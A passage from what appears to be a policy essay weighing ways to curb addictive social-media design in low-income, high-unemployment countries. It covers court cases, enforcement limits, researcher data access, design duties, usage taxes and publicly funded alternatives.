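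The main court ruling also concerns harm to young people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a 20-year-old woman and awarded $6 million in damages, 张 reports. She said she had been hooked since childhood, and the court heard that as a teenager she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media. Her case was about the apps' design. Four American states are separately demanding $1.4 trillion from Meta over features that they say it designed to hook minors.

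Six million dollars is a trivial sum for either company, but thousands of similar awards would not be. An unemployed adult would find such a case harder to win, because the companies could argue that losing a job caused the plaintiff's depression, and the research on heavy use and mental health usually can't rule that out for one person.

### Countries with high unemployment

European law protects people in Europe. Companies may extend some changes to other countries to avoid maintaining two versions of an app, but they can easily set autoplay differently by country.

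Kenya's president, William Ruto, has drawn attention to his country's heavy use of social media but has not proposed changing how the apps work. In July 2026 he urged Kenyans to use social media responsibly and avoid content that fuels division and insecurity, according to *Kenyans spend over four hours on social media daily, ranks top globally* (Kipkemoi, 2026). In the same speech he said security agencies must stop criminality at protests. Kenyans use social media to organise those protests and hold leaders to account, and an election is due in 2027. A government in this position could use a law against harmful feeds to suppress its critics.

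Some design rules would be harder to abuse than others. A right to switch off autoplay applies equally to a comedy clip and a video of a protest. But a duty to show people less "harmful" content, as in the November case against TikTok, requires somebody to decide what is harmful, which is risky where courts are weak.

Countries with small markets also struggle to enforce their rules. In the invented poor country above, a fine of 4% of local revenue would be about $1 million, the cost of the local team for one year. A company that expected one fine every few years would save money by ignoring the rule. The government could threaten to block the app, and Nigeria did block Twitter for seven months from June 2021, but a block cuts off everyone, including people who use the app to sell goods or look for work. Several countries acting together could impose larger fines and would be harder to ignore.

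### Data access

Laws could require platforms to share data with independent researchers. Allcott and colleagues call access to data a priority because it is hard to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. The benefit could be especially large in countries with mass unemployment, where almost nobody has measured how these products affect people without jobs. Researchers could ask volunteers in a national labour survey to share their usage records, and later check who found work.

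The main objection to data access is privacy. Records of what people watch at night, linked to whether they have a job, would be valuable to lenders, scammers and a government looking for dissidents. Asking for consent and keeping the data at a university would reduce the danger, but a government could still demand the records. Data access also wouldn't help users until somebody acted on the findings.

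### Design duties

Governments could require phones and apps to ask people regularly whether they want a time limit, or to set a default limit that users can change. The case for leaving the choice to users is strong because some people overuse their phones much more than others, and a default limit would mostly be a nuisance to those who hardly overuse them.

Bursztyn and colleagues would target features that make life worse for people who stay off an app, such as those that widen the gap between people with and without accounts. A company can use these features to increase demand for its app without improving it. Without them, an unemployed person could read a shop's job advert without joining the app and facing its feed.

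Creators would bear part of the cost if people watched less. If everybody's use fell by 16%, as it did among people who could set their own limits in the American experiment on digital addiction, the income of creators paid by the view would fall by about as much on average. That would be a serious loss for someone in Lagos who lives on a small channel. The loss would be uneven, because a feed ranked by what people are glad to have seen might send more viewers to a repair tutorial and fewer to a prank. Strict rules could also lead companies to withdraw features from small markets when adapting them costs more than the market brings in.

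### Taxes

A tax on advertising revenue would raise money but do little to change what companies aim for, because a company taxed at 5% still earns more when people watch more. A tax on long use would change the incentive. A tax of 1 cent on each hour after the first two each day would take most of the 1.4 cents an hour that Snap earns in the example, but an hour of use in North America would still bring in 11 cents after tax.

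Such a tax would rely on the companies' own records of use, and it would apply equally to an hour of electrical training and an hour of prank videos. Companies might respond by showing more adverts in the first two hours. A tax on users' mobile data would be easier to collect but worse for people without an income. They would pay it on job applications and messages to friends as well as on videos.

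### Publicly funded alternatives

A government or charity could pay for products that don't depend on adverts. This is more promising for a career chatbot, which may need only one good conversation to be useful, than for a feed. The students Bursztyn and colleagues studied stayed on TikTok largely because other people used it, and a new public feed would start with hardly any users. A state that ran its own feed could also fill it with propaganda.

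Paying existing companies to reduce use of their apps would avoid the problem of finding an audience, but it would reward them for having made those apps hard to put down, and somebody would have to check that they complied. The money also has better-tested uses. The $2.5 million a year that might compensate a company for 10% less use among 5 million people would pay for more than 50,000 job-seekers to get LinkedIn training like that in the South African trial, although some of them would take jobs that others would have had.
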